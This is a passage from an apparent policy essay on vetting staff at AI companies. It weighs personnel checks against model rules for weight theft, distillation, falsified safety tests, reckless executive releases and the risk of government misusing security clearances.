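- **Motive:** how it checks people before hiring them for high-risk jobs, every known breach of security rules, whether malicious or not, and the number of people it has flagged as possible risks, as far as employment and privacy law allow.
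- **Opportunity:** roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to versions without the usual safety filters.

The company would update the report every three months, and within 14 days if new facts undermined its case. The material on employees would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a description of the controls could help a thief evade them.

The access counts may be the most useful part. A regulator would learn from them how many people can reach the weights, which is what the two senators asked nine companies, and would easily notice a rise from 30 to 300 in the next report.

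The vetting figures are harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged people, alongside thorough vetting, as evidence of safety. But the check in the earlier example would flag about 203 of the invented company's 4,000 staff, nearly all of them innocent, while a company that checked nobody would flag none. A regulator would need to know how many people the company had checked and how often the check found planted test cases. Managers might also discourage staff from recording minor breaches if the company had to report each one to the government.

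A company's admission of weakness can be more useful to a regulator than these figures. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. A regulator that knows this can ask what the company plans to do about it, whereas a summary of background checks could falsely reassure the regulator.

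### Rivals that need no insider

Even perfect vetting might protect very little, because rivals can learn from models that are already public. Toner cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, study it and remove its safeguards. If rivals can stay within months of the leaders in these ways, vetting may drive away good researchers to protect a small, temporary lead.

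According to Toner, distillation cannot copy a whole model and mainly supplies data for training another one. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, whereas an insider can take the weights of an unreleased model and the method for training the next one.

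The objection is still a good reason to keep vetting narrow. Suppose a theft would cost the invented company $400 million if rivals had no other way to catch up, but distillation and open models already give them half of what they would gain from the theft. The theft would then cost $200 million. That is less than the $220 million needed to justify stricter checks on every new researcher, but well above the $44 million needed to justify them for the most sensitive posts.

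In a similar adjustment, the EU code exempts a model from its security duties, including background checks, if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for protecting weights but is less suitable for protecting training methods, because a weak model may use an idea that would greatly improve a strong one.

### Executives and reckless decisions

Vetting does not restrain the people in charge. An executive with no debts, no foreign ties and an honest record can still release a dangerous model because a competitor is about to launch one. Executives also control the vetting office, so stricter checks may give them more power over employees who object.

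Extending vetting to executives would help only a little. A facility clearance already requires checks on a company's key managers, but under the guidelines vetters look for disloyalty and unreliability, not a willingness to take risks with public safety. Rules for AI models have to address that. A company can satisfy the EU code by making a board committee responsible for overseeing risk and having a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor it. The accord's board committees have a similar purpose, but the companies' own boards will run them.

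Since 2016, British regulators have had to approve senior bankers before they take up their posts, and they can penalise them personally for failures in their own areas. An AI law could do the same for whoever signs off on a model's release. The risk of a personal penalty would give that person a stronger reason than a company fine to question a test result that favours release.

### Government leverage over research

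A government that decides who may work on AI can put pressure on a company without passing a law or winning a court case. The Trump administration has already used other powers in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). Anthropic took the dispute to court.

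If the 100 people in a company's top-level posts had needed clearances, officials could have suspended a few of those clearances instead. Judges generally leave such decisions to the executive, and the public might never have heard about the suspensions. The clearances that the NSA has considered for cryptography research would make that field dependent on officials in the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. Having the NSA vet staff as well could make this problem worse, because a company that challenged its decision on a model might fear for its employees' clearances.

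Governments can partly address this by separating decisions about staff from decisions about models. The EU code ties background checks to model rules but leaves the checks to companies, so no official approves individual researchers. The United States could likewise keep the agency that assesses models out of decisions about staff.

Vetting could also be a job for the self-regulatory organisation proposed in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Congress would authorise this body to set and enforce standards for AI companies and certify outside evaluators. The article does not propose that it handle vetting, but the American securities industry offers a precedent. Its self-regulator, FINRA, requires firms to investigate the character and record of people they register, and it can bar individuals, including executives, from the industry. Federal law separately requires firms to fingerprint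 many staff for an FBI check. A president would find it harder to use a self-regulator against one company. But it might be too lenient with the companies that funded it, so a government department would have to supervise it.

These safeguards reduce the government's leverage but don't remove it. An administration willing to misuse export rules or contracts could misuse a vetting scheme too, which is a reason to restrict clearances to the few jobs where an insider could do the most harm.

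### Five failures compared

| Failure | What checks on people can do | What model rules can do | Addressed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Vetting, limits on access and two-person approval make it harder | Require security before the theft, but not control the stolen copy | Both, until the weights leave |
| Departing expert | Protect files but not memory | Nothing | Neither |
| Distillation | Nothing, because the culprit is a customer | Require developers to limit and monitor suspicious use | Model rules, partly |
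| Falsified safety test | Logs, a second tester and protected reporting can expose it | Require outsiders to repeat the test | Both |
| Reckless release decided by executives | Very little, though staff may report it | Require outside review and make executives answerable | Model rules, if they are binding |

Where the table says "both", one kind of control may still work much better than the other. Suppose each of the invented company's 100 testers has a one in 1,000 chance of falsifying a test in a given year, so the chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent. If vetting at hiring stops 9 percent of eventual wrongdoers, as Jaros and colleagues' study suggested for thieves, that risk falls only to about 8.7 percent. If an outsider repeats 50 random questions from every test, and one in ten records in any falsified test is wrong, the risk of an undetected fraud falls to about 0.05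 percent.

This calculation assumes that a repeated question always exposes a false record. Real models may answer the same question differently each time, so the outsider would need more than 50. Repeating tests is still a much stronger control than deeper vetting in this case, so a regulator worried about dishonest testers should secure access for outside evaluators first.

Theft of model weights calls for the opposite order, because nobody can undo it. Limits on access and checks on the few people who still have it must work before anyone steals the weights.

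The United States still has few binding rules on reckless AI releases, and officials may use whatever power they have. In June 2026, for instance, they applied an export rule about foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, although their stated concern was a weakness in the safeguards. A law that let officials suspend an unsafe release directly could have addressed that weakness without restricting anyone by nationality.
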